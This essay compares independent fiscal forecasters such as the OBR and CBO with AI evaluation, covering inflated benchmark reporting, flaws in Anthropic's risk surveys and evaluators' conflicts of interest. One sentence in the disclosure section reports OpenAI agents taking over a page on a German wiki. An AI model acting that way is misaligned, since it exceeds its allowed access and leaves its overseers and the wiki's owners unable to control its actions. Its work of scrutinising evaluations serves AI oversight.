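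Britain has a weak version of this safeguard. Under the original 2011 Charter, the government could disagree with the OBR's forecasts if it explained why to Parliament. No Chancellor seems to have done so, perhaps because rejecting the official forecast would alarm investors. In 2022, Liz Truss's government avoided having to accept or reject a forecast by announcing its tax cuts without one. Since 2024, Parliament has required the Treasury to ask the OBR for a forecast before ministers announce large tax or spending measures to the Commons. If the Treasury doesn't, the OBR must alert the Treasury Committee and publish its own costing. Temporary measures in an emergency are exempt.

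Explanations are useful only if they answer the criticism. Van Geest noted that the British government's yearly reply to the OBR's report on long-term risks is about five pages long, which readers find superficial. She advised Parliament to ask for something specific, such as options for stabilising the debt. The same would apply to an AI developer that had to explain why it released a model against an evaluator's advice.

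*Constitutional role of independent fiscal institutions in the Eurozone* argues that comply-or-explain rules could help parliaments regain influence over budgets, provided the fiscal body's information is reliable and independent of the government. This seems right, but a parliament also has to be willing to challenge the government. In most parliamentary systems the government's own supporters have a majority, and they may be satisfied with a five-page explanation.

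### How governments have weakened forecasters

**Hungary** had a model fiscal council for less than two years. Parliament created it in 2008 with three members on nine-year terms and its own staff of economists. In late 2010 the council criticised the budget plans of Viktor Orbán's new government, and parliament cut almost all of the council's funding and abolished its staff. Its replacement consisted of the central bank governor, the head of the state audit office and a chair named by the president.

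A new constitution then gave this council a veto over budgets, so on paper it was more powerful than the one it replaced. But it had hardly any staff to question the government's figures. Long terms had protected the old members only as long as parliament left the law alone. Orbán's party had the two-thirds majority needed to change even the constitution, so domestic law could hardly have saved the old council. The current EU directive might at least discourage such a move.

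**Canada**'s first Parliamentary Budget Officer, Kevin Page, depended on the Library of Parliament for his budget, and the prime minister's government could dismiss him at will. In October 2008, during an election campaign, he estimated that the war in Afghanistan could cost Canada up to C$18 billion by 2011. The Library then held his budget at about C$1.8 million for the following year instead of raising it to C$2.8 million as planned. He got the increase later. When he asked departments for details of the 2012 spending cuts, many refused. He went to court, which dismissed his case on procedural grounds in 2013.

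In 2017 Parliament made the office separate from the Library. The officer now serves for seven years, and both chambers must approve the appointment. The government can remove the officer only for cause and at the request of both chambers. But it can still appoint an interim officer for up to six months without a vote, as it did in September 2025. The interim officer promptly asked the OECD for the first external review in the office's history.

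In the **United States**, Congress has left the CBO's structure alone but fought over which figures count. In 2017 some House Republicans proposed abolishing the CBO division that estimates the cost of bills, along with its 89 jobs, but the House rejected this by more than two to one. In 2025 the White House accused the CBO of partisan bias over its estimates for President Trump's tax and spending bill, although the CBO's director, Phillip Swagel, had worked in George W. Bush's Treasury.

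The CBO estimated that the Senate's version of the bill would add about $3.3 trillion to deficits over ten years, compared with existing law, under which many tax cuts were about to expire. Senate Republicans preferred to assume that those tax cuts would continue anyway. On that assumption, extending them cost nothing and the bill saved about $0.5 trillion. The CBO published both figures. The law lets the budget committees decide which estimates to use in enforcing Congress's own budget rules, so senators could use the second figure, and the CBO, though independent in what it published, had no control over that choice.

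Its leadership is also about to become an issue, because the director's term ends on 3 January 2027, the day members of the new Congress take office. The director may stay on until the leaders of the two chambers choose a successor.

### The OBR's early release and the inquiry that followed

In Britain, the recent crisis began with a mistake by the OBR. On 26 November 2025, people outside government opened its report on the Budget in the hour before the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, presented the Budget to Parliament. The OBR's *Annual report* (2026) attributes the early access to a technical misconfiguration on its website. The OBR called the incident the worst failure in its 15-year history, and its chair, Richard Hughes, resigned on 1 December.

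The OBR was already involved in a political argument. Two days after the Budget, Hughes had published what its forecasts had shown at each stage of the preparations. By the end of October, they showed the government meeting its main fiscal rule with about £4 billion to spare, before any new measures. The opposition said Reeves had made the outlook sound worse than this in a speech on 4 November. David Miles of the OBR told MPs her remarks were consistent with the forecast, according to Hansard's record of a debate on 3 December.

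Some of the remedies make the OBR less independent in small ways. The Treasury now posts the OBR's market-sensitive reports on GOV.UK, the government's website, an interim arrangement that makes sense for security. The Treasury also announced that the OBR wouldn't publish the full timetable of its forecasts before the spring 2026 statement, because the dates had encouraged speculation. Curtice and colleagues would instead publish the forecast before ministers add their measures, as the Dutch do. They also link the website failure to the OBR's small staff and very broad job, and want Parliament to set its budget.

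The Treasury Committee opened an inquiry on 12 December 2025 and published its report, *Don't shoot the messenger* (2026), on 23 September 2026. The report rejects any fundamental change to the OBR's position or independence. It recommends an additional ten-year forecast, which wouldn't affect the fiscal rules, and a parliamentary debate on the OBR's long-term projections. The committee had not listed a government response by the start of October. The committee has some interest of its own in keeping the current system, which gives it a veto.

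The committee can veto a candidate for chair, but it can't make the Treasury propose a good one quickly. During the vacancy, the Treasury took more than six months to nominate Jonathan Haskel, whom the committee approved in July 2026.

### Do unelected forecasters steer policy?

Critics say that unelected forecasters have come to decide what governments can do. Merlo and Leung (2025) give a careful version of this objection in *Is the Office for Budget Responsibility anti-democratic?* A forecast depends on choices about how the economy works, and ministers know their plans will be judged by it. They may therefore favour small measures whose effects the OBR can estimate over ambitious ones whose effects it can't.

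The OBR, for example, counts a policy's effect on the economy's capacity only if the policy would change potential output by at least 0.1% by the fifth year. Research funding and education may take longer than that to pay off, so the forecast would count only their cost. Elmendorf also objects that any such threshold can separate two similar infrastructure plans, giving one credit for growth and the other, just below the line, none.

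The usual reply is that forecasters inform and politicians decide. When members of Congress told Elmendorf that nobody had elected him, he agreed, and said this was why the CBO never recommends a policy. Merlo and Leung largely accept this reply. They think an expert body should handle economists' disagreements about how to reach a goal, but not political disagreements about the goal itself. They also think ministers are at fault if they hide behind the OBR when they could explain why they disagree with it.

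Davies (2026), in *headroom on the headroom*, argues that the fiscal rules lead to wasteful stop-start investment. The rules compare a distant forecast with a fixed target, so every new forecast produces either a "war chest" or a "black hole", though much of that gap is noise. Governments then adjust their investment plans, because these are easier to cut than staff.

The evidence supports Davies's point that the forecasts are noisy. In March 2025 the government had a margin of £9.9 billion against its main fiscal rule. Before the pandemic, the OBR's forecasts for three years ahead missed by an average of 1% of GDP, which is about £30 billion in today's economy, or three times that margin. Davies also argues that fiscal policy has been worse since 2010, but this is weak evidence against the OBR because Britain also had a pandemic, an energy crisis and very slow growth in that period.

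Meg Hillier, who chairs the Treasury Committee, replies that Chancellors choose to leave such thin margins. She is right, and giving the forecast back to the Treasury wouldn't make it less noisy. It would only let ministers err in whichever direction suits them. From the 2025-26 financial year, Parliament requires the OBR to judge the government against its main fiscal rules once a year instead of twice, which should help.

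The objection about slow-acting policies is harder to answer. Elmendorf favours a ten-year forecast because it would give education and infrastructure more time to show results. Van Geest also likes longer forecasts but doubts that economists can say precisely how much growth a given education budget will produce.

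## Do AI developers' own assessments favour the developer?

AI developers still run most of the tests that determine how capable or safe their models look, whereas Britain's Chancellor no longer writes the forecast used to judge whether a budget meets the government's rules. The results developers publish have often favoured them, usually because of the version tested, the computing budget or the wording, and seldom because a number was false. The evidence consists of individual cases, because no study has separated the effect of bias from these other causes in the way that matched pairs of forecasts did for stock analysts.

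### The two FrontierMath scores

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model could solve 25% of the problems in FrontierMath. Epoch AI, the research institute that created the benchmark, later tested the released model and found that it solved only about 10%, in results published on 18 April 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the questions and could see the solutions to all but 50 of them (Epoch AI, *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*).

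Chance can't account for a gap of 15 points on a test of this size, but the two scores came from different sets of problems. One set had 180 problems and the other 290, according to an Epoch statement quoted in BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*. A score of 25% on the smaller set is 45 correct answers. If the larger set contained all 180 of those problems, o3 would have scored at least 15.5% on it, even if it had failed all 110 extra problems. In that case, harder problems could explain at most about two-thirds of the gap.

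The model had also changed. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a different benchmark and had tested o3 before its release, wrote that the public version was a different model, tuned for chat and products. It added that every version on sale used less computing power than the one it had tested. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said on a livestream that the released o3 was better optimised for speed and practical use.

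Differences in computing power may explain the whole gap. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had said that o3 scored 25% with "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that it used a lot of computing power while answering. Dataconomy reports that OpenAI's published results also included a lower figure that matched Epoch's 10%. It would therefore be unfair to call the 25% false. But most people remembered the higher number, and customers couldn't get that performance from the product they could buy.

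Even an accurate score can suggest more ability than a model has. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* reports that o3-mini, a smaller model from early 2025 that also did well on FrontierMath, couldn't, to the writer's knowledge, solve any recent International Mathematical Olympiad problem. It suggests that part of the explanation might be how OpenAI elicited the model's abilities.

### Changing the test between releases

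Buyers often compare a new model's score with its predecessor's, but the comparison works only if the developer tested both models in the same way. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems for a model to fix, was long the best-known test of coding ability. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, changed its set-up for the test several times, including twice in 2026, and its rivals used their own set-ups.

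| Model | Tasks used | Set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 489 | Command line, file editor and planning tool |
| Claude 4 | 500 | No planning tool, reasoning switched off |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 500 | Apparently the same, averaged over 5 trials |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 500 | Reasoning switched on, averaged over 25 trials |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (2026) | 500 | Maximum reasoning effort, averaged over 5 trials |
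| OpenAI's o3-mini | 477 | Averaged over 4 trials |
| Google's Gemini 3 | Apparently 500 | Command line, file editor and a tool for submitting answers, averaged over 10 trials |

Averaging over more trials makes a score less noisy but doesn't raise it on average. Leaving out tasks can raise it a little. A model that solves 80% of 477 tasks would score 76.3% on the full 500 if it failed all 23 omitted tasks, so the omission adds at most 3.7 points. Reasoning could matter much more. Anthropic switched it on for Opus 4.6 but not for Opus 4.5, so some of the newer model's improvement may have come from the setting. Measuring how much would require rerunning Opus 4.5 with reasoning on.

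None of this proves that Anthropic was trying to inflate its scores. At least one change, switching reasoning off for Claude 4, probably lowered them. In the hectic weeks before a release, a developer that planned ten trials may publish five because the others crashed. Customers can also switch reasoning on, so a score with reasoning may be closer to the performance they will get. Still, the developer makes each of these choices privately and can see the results before it decides.

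### Publishing the best of ten

A developer that publishes only the best of several equally good variants overstates its score through luck alone, and the overstatement grows with the number it tests. For $n$ variants with normally distributed noise, the expected overstatement, in standard deviations of that noise, is

$$E[\max] = n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx,$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density and $\Phi$ is the probability that a score falls below $x$. This gives zero for one variant, 1.54 for ten and about 2.0 for 27. The first few extra variants therefore add the most.

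*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh, Nan and colleagues, examined the leaderboard now called Arena, where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena turns these votes into ratings like those of chess players. The paper found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants there before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a smaller developer whose models compete on the same leaderboard, so they had a conflict of interest too.

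The standard error of a model's rating helps estimate how much Meta could have gained from luck alone. If a model wins about half its contests against opponents with well-established ratings, this error is roughly $347/\sqrt{V}$ points after $V$ votes. With 3,000 votes that is about 6 points, so the best of ten identical variants would look about 10 points too good and the best of 27 about 13. When Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, the copies' ratings differed by 17 points. Differences of this size can move a model several places on a crowded leaderboard.

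This kind of luck disappears if Arena collects new votes after a release, because the lucky variant falls back to its true rating. But Arena's voters usually prefer some variants to others, and a company that can test 27 will find one they reliably prefer. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing ten variants of differing ability raised the best rating by about 100 points.

Arena objected that this simulation treated real differences in quality as an unfair advantage. It also said that any developer could submit private variants, and that it made no sense to publish ratings for models the public couldn't use. The first objection seems right, since picking your best product isn't cheating, but it matters whether the variant is better in general or only better at winning votes. A chat version of Llama 4 that Meta had customised for human preferences ranked second on Arena, while the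 version Meta released to the public ranked about 30 places lower.

After the Llama 4 affair, Arena tightened its rules to make results more reproducible. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from Arena's contests, which developers can use to learn what voters like. After their study, Arena promised a new method of choosing which models to show voters, but it did not adopt their proposal to publish the scores of every private variant.

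Arena began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and is now a company with commercial ties to the developers it ranks. It raised $100 million in 2025 and began selling evaluation services that September, with AI developers among its customers. In January 2026 it raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion. Andreessen Horowitz, which co-led the first investment round, also owns shares in some AI developers. Arena's position looks a bit like that of a credit rating agency, except that the public casts the votes. A customer would find it hard to buy a better rating directly, but Arena decides how many model variants a company may test and how much data it gets back.

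### Sixteen employees and a very low risk

Outsiders can't rerun a safety judgement the way they can rerun a benchmark. METR has come closest to giving a second opinion, by reviewing the claims about automated AI research in Anthropic's risk reports. The worry is that models able to do such research could speed up the creation of more dangerous models before anyone knows how to control them.

In February 2026 Anthropic put the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development at "very low". Most of its tests of autonomous work were no longer informative because its models scored too close to the top, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to the model's tools.

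METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence inadequate to show this. The most reassuring answer employees could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen such answers would be consistent with a true chance of 1% or of 49%, so they are weak evidence that the risk is very low.

Five of the 16 participants at first chose a more worrying answer. Anthropic asked those five what they had meant but doesn't seem to have asked the other eleven, so it would have missed anyone who had misread the question in the opposite direction. Anthropic then wrote that "none of the participants believed" that the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered, as METR pointed out in its original review, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no.

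The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Staff read at the start that Anthropic would use the survey to rule the next level of danger in or out, and the crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR called the framing a minor issue. It also doubted that employees could judge how AI affected their work, because people had done this badly in its own randomised trials. But that error needn't favour Anthropic. Experienced programmers in a 2025 METR trial thought that AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down, and a similar mistake in the survey would have made the model look more capable than it was.

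METR's other main objection was that Anthropic's argument relied on the model being unable to fully automate research, when AI progress could accelerate dramatically without full automation. For instance, models might run all the experiments while people only chose the direction. METR was therefore uncertain whether ruling out full automation was enough to call the risk low.

METR agreed with the conclusion anyway because it had run its own tests of Opus 4.6, and by then the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. Without that outside evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. Anthropic seems to have been right about the risk, but a reader couldn't have known this from its published argument.

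The selective follow-up, the miscount and the wording all favoured a low estimate. Bias would produce this pattern, but so would honest researchers who already felt sure of the answer. Anthropic was fairly open about the flaws. It disclosed the five initial answers in its system card and told METR about the missing one. It could have vetoed the whole review but didn't. The private material it shared, such as examples of the model's mistakes, made the risk look lower than the public evidence did.

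### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In August, the private version of Anthropic's second risk report was more worrying than the public one. The report covered models up to 15 July, and its public version said that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) repeated this to investors the same day. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

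METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". But Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, so the public sentence probably matched its best guess but left out the uncertainty.

An example with an invented margin of error shows how much this can matter. If the estimate of 1.97 has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.3, there is a 46% chance that the true factor is above two. Lowering the estimate to 1.85, to allow for Anthropic's suspicion that it was too high, still leaves a 31% chance. A reader who saw only "not yet" would probably have guessed a much lower chance.

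In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This disagreement is more serious than the one in February because such a threshold is meant to prompt action before the risk becomes high. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further after reading her colleagues' eleven-week assessment of research inside Anthropic, writing that the company appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). Outsiders can't easily settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

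The estimate also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz notes that recent unreleased models raised one estimate of the speed-up from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier system card, to about 1.9. Someone who followed only Anthropic's public releases would not have seen these stronger models, and could more easily have concluded that nothing had changed. With o3, by contrast, the public had heard about a stronger version than it could buy.

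Anthropic also revised the threshold between its two reports, as the contents list of its *Risk Report* (2026) shows. The revision may well have been an improvement, and the best task-based tests had saturated anyway, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security blogger. But Anthropic wrote the threshold, changed it and then judged whether its own models had crossed it, knowing that it might have to act if they had.

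### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI went through a similar process with a goal it was keen to reach. In autumn 2025 it said it wanted an "automated research intern" by September 2026. On 6 September 2026 it announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had succeeded "according to our measurements". It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

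Most of the evidence concerned how much researchers were using AI agents. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of computing a day, and agents together put in 3.1 workdays for every human workday. Researchers were running more experiments than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, although they also had far more computing power. These figures show that agents had become a normal part of the work, but not that an agent could do a particular job well.

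The success rates are more relevant but hard to interpret. An AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded, and OpenAI left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, agents clearly succeed at 40, clearly fail at 20, and have uncertain outcomes on the other 40. The published rate would be 67%, but the true rate could be from 40% to 80%. OpenAI also wrote that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. This doesn't contradict the claim, because OpenAI's definition allows for human direction. But OpenAI didn't say what success rate on tasks of several days would meet the goal.

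Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the result. The article accepts that the figures are probably accurate, which seems the right way to frame the problem. A British Chancellor can choose a fiscal rule, but the OBR decides whether the forecast meets it. OpenAI both set the goal for its intern and decided whether it had been met. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, specified that the company had met the goal "according to its own metrics", but readers who saw only the headline claim would have missed that qualification.

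OpenAI warned that overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace with these measures, and it called its methods preliminary. Its interest in the result is also mixed. An automated intern impresses investors, but the announcement could invite regulation, because faster AI research is one of the dangers that safety frameworks are meant to detect. OpenAI said it would welcome a legal duty on all developers to track this kind of progress publicly.

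### What developers do better

Developers often know more about their models than outsiders could find out in the time available. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and a staff interview. METR had access to the model for ten business days and ran only a few tests of its own. An outside assessment like this can catch bad reasoning by the developer, but it can't confirm most of the scores.

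Developers are also usually better at getting the best performance out of their models, because they know which tools and settings work best. This is an advantage when testing for dangerous abilities, since attackers may eventually find the same settings. An outsider's lower score isn't necessarily more accurate. If o3 could solve a quarter of FrontierMath with enough computing power, the developer's 25% was the better estimate of what the technology could do, although the outside score of 10% was a better guide to the product.

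Developers' own assessments also have the advantage of speed. On 7 August OpenAI restricted its own use of its Astra model because of preliminary evidence that it had critical hacking abilities, weeks before outsiders could buy it. METR began reviewing Anthropic's February report on 6 March and delivered its review on 27 April. By then Anthropic had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review didn't cover. The review of the August report appeared almost four months after the last date the report covered.

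Some developers also publish results that make them look bad. Anthropic disclosed in an August risk report that filters meant to stop its models helping with biological weapons had not run on its contractors' conversations for eleven months, until April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* considers this the most serious disclosure in the report. In the same report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk posed by misaligned models from very low to low. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been sceptical of such reports but changed his mind because Anthropic revealed alarming things it didn't have to disclose.

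He added the condition that the company wasn't silently omitting the worst of it, which readers cannot check. OpenAI disclosed a good deal about its security problems that summer, but in early September, Kahn reports, evidence emerged that its agents had taken over a page on a German wiki and that OpenAI had not told the public. A company's damaging disclosure about itself is likely to be true, but it is only weak evidence that nothing worse remains unpublished.

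An unfavourable finding may also harm a developer less than it seems to. According to figures OpenAI itself published, the computing power allocated to that class of model in the training work it analysed fell by 59% in the week after the Astra restrictions, but researchers offset about 85% of the fall by moving to other models. If this is typical, the prospect of losing research time gives developers less reason to hide a dangerous result than one might expect, though a delayed release could still be expensive.

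### Separating bias from skill

A developer that scores its model higher than outsiders do might be exaggerating, or it might be better at eliciting the model's abilities. Comparing results on tests of ordinary and dangerous abilities could help distinguish the two explanations. Better elicitation should raise the developer's scores on both kinds of test, whereas bias should usually raise its scores for ordinary abilities and lower them for dangerous ones.

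If skill has an effect of $s$ and bias an effect of $b$, and each effect is the same size on both kinds of test, the developer's score will exceed the outsider's by $s + b$ on ordinary tests and by $s - b$ on dangerous ones. Half the difference between these two gaps is $b$. If a developer scored 8 points above outsiders at mathematics and 2 points above them at hacking, skill would have raised both scores by 5 points, while bias would have raised the mathematics score by 3 and lowered the hacking score by 3.

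Real tests wouldn't satisfy these assumptions exactly, and some developers may want a high hacking score for publicity. But even a rough comparison, covering many models and several developers, would be more informative than another disputed score. Both sides would have to test the same version of each model on the same problems, and publish every result with the settings they used. The two sides of the FrontierMath dispute used different problems and probably different versions of o3.

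## What ties do outside AI evaluators have to the companies they assess?

Comparing developers' scores with outside evaluators' scores is more useful if the evaluators have no stake in the result. But nearly every outside evaluator has some tie to the developers it assesses, and the strongest tie often isn't money. METR, for instance, refuses payment from AI developers but uses free computing from them and hires their former staff. Nobody seems to have shown that such a tie changed a published finding, but people outside these organizations would rarely be able to tell.

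### Who funds the evaluations in system cards

The broadest evidence on funding comes from *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, the 2026 study behind the earlier figure that 68% of cited evaluations are internal. It traced each of the 519 evaluations in 75 public system cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. About 166 were external, or roughly two per card. The same outside evaluators appeared repeatedly across different developers' cards, and some received money from developers they helped to evaluate.

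Much of the other money came from a small set of donors, companies and governments. The researchers found that the funding was significantly more concentrated than chance would produce. If 20 equally active funders made 100 grants at random, each would make about five and the busiest would probably make nine or ten, so chance couldn't explain a funder that made 30. This is a fairly weak test, since donors aren't equally rich and any field with one very large donor would probably give the same result.

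Concentration matters mainly because it can make a second opinion less valuable. In the invented example of the strict assessor, one pass lowered the chance that a model was unsafe from 30% to 4.5%. A second pass from an equally strict assessor with unrelated errors would lower it to about 0.5%. If both assessors rely on the same donor and have the same blind spots, the second pass might barely lower it at all.

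The study covers only the funding that evaluators and funders disclose, so it could miss some ties. A count of evaluations also gives a routine benchmark run the same weight as a month of expert testing. Knowing who ran a test doesn't always reveal who paid to create it. Open Philanthropy, a large donor now called Coefficient Giving, funded several benchmarks that the UK and US government institutes later used to test Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The benchmarks included Cybench, a test of hacking skill, and some of METR's tasks.

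### Six evaluators compared

| Evaluator | Money and products | Other ties |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Takes no payment from developers but accepts free tokens | Employs former OpenAI and Anthropic staff; has shared a building with developers' staff |
| Apollo Research | Offers a product, Watcher | Needs developers' consent to test unreleased models |
| Transluce | Non-profit; offers a product, Docent | A co-author of one of its reports had consulted for OpenAI |
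| Epoch AI | Does paid work for companies; owns AI and chip stocks | Built FrontierMath with OpenAI's money |
| UK AI Security Institute | Taxpayers fund it | Ministers set its priorities; developers grant access voluntarily |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Taxpayers fund it | The administration sets its priorities; developers grant access voluntarily |

Whether free tokens count as payment depends on how many the evaluator receives. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no money from Anthropic for its eleven-week assessment inside the company, but that Anthropic supplied tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis. Gyges objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that tokens are AI developers' main product and that METR's are worth millions of dollars.

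That is plausible for METR as a whole. If its 35 or so employees used AI as heavily as the median OpenAI researcher did in September, at roughly $600 a day, they would use about $5 million worth of tokens a year. But the work at Anthropic took the equivalent of only two and a half full-time people, who at the same rate would have used around $80,000 of tokens at list prices. This doesn't look like enough to buy a favourable opinion, and METR accepts tokens from more than one developer. Losing all its tokens would hurt METR much more than losing that amount.

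Epoch AI takes a more commercial approach, charging its partners at least as much as industry consultants would so that it doesn't subsidise their work. It puts any profit into its research. It also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks within a diversified portfolio, which gives it a small interest in good news about AI in general. That interest could be more specific if the portfolio includes Google or Meta, whose models Epoch also tests.

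Selling software may also tie evaluators to the companies they assess. A developer that bought Apollo's or Transluce's software could use its purchases to reward or punish its assessor without paying for an assessment. But evaluators need resources, and Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little without enough of them. Software sales are one source. Donations are another, but Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes them as unpredictable and insufficient.

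### How OpenAI came to fund FrontierMath

FrontierMath is the clearest case of a benchmark with an undisclosed sponsor. OpenAI funded it and had access to most of the solutions. Dozens of mathematicians wrote the problems for Epoch AI, which announced the benchmark in November 2024 without telling them about the funding or the access. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the public learned of both only on the day OpenAI announced o3's score.

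The disclosure came in a revised version of Epoch's paper, where it was easy to miss, and the story spread only in January 2025. Carina Hong, a doctoral student at Stanford, then wrote that six mathematicians who had contributed to the benchmark told her they hadn't known OpenAI would have exclusive access, and that most weren't sure they would have taken part if they had known. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's founders, admitted that Epoch had made a mistake and said that when it agreed to keep the partnership secret, it should have bargained harder for the right to tell contributors. He also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

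Even if OpenAI kept that promise, it could have used its private copy of the test to try several versions of a model and announce the best score, much as Meta could on Arena.

As a check, Epoch did not give OpenAI the solutions to 50 problems. If o3 had done much worse on those than on the other 250, people would have suspected that it had learned the answers. But with a sample of only 50, the gap for a model that solves about a fifth of the problems would have to be around 12 points to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The check could expose blatant cheating but would probably miss a five-point overstatement.

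By February 2025, Epoch AI had published a commitment to disclose any research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry. That would deal with the secrecy if Epoch discloses each agreement when it begins work, rather than waiting until the sponsor has something to announce.

### METR's test and the Forum's standard

Under its conflict-of-interest policy, METR writes down the full details of any potential conflict among the staff working on an assessment, and how those people contributed. It then asks whether a reasonable person outside METR who read this record would have materially less trust in the assessment. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) quotes this test approvingly and argues that many evaluators would fail it.

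The test resembles the SEC's standard of a reasonable investor who knows all the facts. But METR applies the test to itself, whereas the SEC can overrule an auditor. The test is also about trust in the whole assessment, so METR could reasonably pass a report with one conflicted contributor among many.

AEF-1 is a more detailed standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve organisations. Transluce's *Governance* dates it to 4 December 2025 and explains that Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, so the evaluators wrote these rules for themselves. Bak-Coleman quotes or describes four of its independence clauses:

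- Under clause 2.2, the developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator.
- Clause 2.4 requires the evaluator to disclose clearly any potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation.
- Clause 2.4(3) covers shareholdings, and would require an evaluator to disclose a stake that a competing developer holds in it.
- Clause 2.4(5) asks whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or one of its direct competitors.

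Apart from the ban on control, these clauses mostly require disclosure, so an evaluator with a serious conflict can still comply by reporting it. METR, Transluce and SecureBio, which studies biological risks, were early adopters.

The AI Evaluator Forum went further in September with an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which more than a hundred researchers and practitioners signed. It would rule out evaluators that a frontier developer owns or governs, that do other significant business with one, or that accept pay contingent on their findings. Developers could still pay for their own assessments. A ban on contingent pay might not change much. Plants in Gujarat didn't need to make an auditor's fee depend on a pass, because they could hire a different auditor the next year. The signatories seem aware of this, since they also want funding arrangements that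 make evaluators confident they will stay funded after an unflattering report.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants evaluators that hold no equity in it and don't depend on it. It names METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators it is working with. Accenture has annual revenue of about $70 billion, so it hardly depends on Anthropic. But in December 2025 the two companies announced a multi-year partnership to bring Anthropic's models to large businesses, with plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use them. If the partnership counts as significant business, Accenture would fail the Forum's test despite passing Anthropic's.

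The Forum's stricter rule seems better here. Auditors that sold consulting to their audit clients raised the same problem, and a large firm can be financially independent of a client even when the partners who run that client's account depend on it financially.

### Where the rules leave gaps

Bak-Coleman published his criticisms of AEF-1 on 3 December 2026. He thinks the standard would have fewer gaps if it had drawn on older policies from medicine. The standard's 39 references are almost all about AI, and about a third cite the group's own work. His examples come largely from evaluators' and developers' own pages, so the basic facts don't seem to be in dispute, but it is much less clear what they imply about the assessments.

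One of METR's evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic during the assessment that METR published in November. METR answered "No" to AEF-1's question about simultaneous employment, which was literally correct. Bak-Coleman cites the disclosures section of METR's own report, so METR seems to have disclosed the talks itself.

This is probably the most serious of his examples. The team was small, so one person could have had a lot of influence, and a job at an AI developer can be worth far more than a salary at a non-profit. Similarly, stock analysts seemed to slant their forecasts about banks that might later hire them. American accountants' ethics rules require a member of an audit team to leave the team while discussing employment with the client. METR could easily adopt the same rule.

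METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Which finding the company would have preferred is unclear. Rapid progress could worry a regulator, but it may appeal to investors, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

Tom Cunningham left OpenAI in 2025 and joined METR. In May 2026, METR credited him in a report that assessed OpenAI and other companies. The AEF-1 checklist did not lead METR to mention his previous job. By comparison, the journal *PNAS* asks authors to declare interests from the previous 48 months.

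Former employees don't always favour their old employers. *Wired* reported in December 2025 that Cunningham had left OpenAI after warning colleagues that its economic research team was at risk of becoming an advocacy arm for the company. A reader might therefore expect any bias he has to be against OpenAI. Past jobs are worth disclosing for this reason, even if nobody can tell which way they bias someone's judgement.

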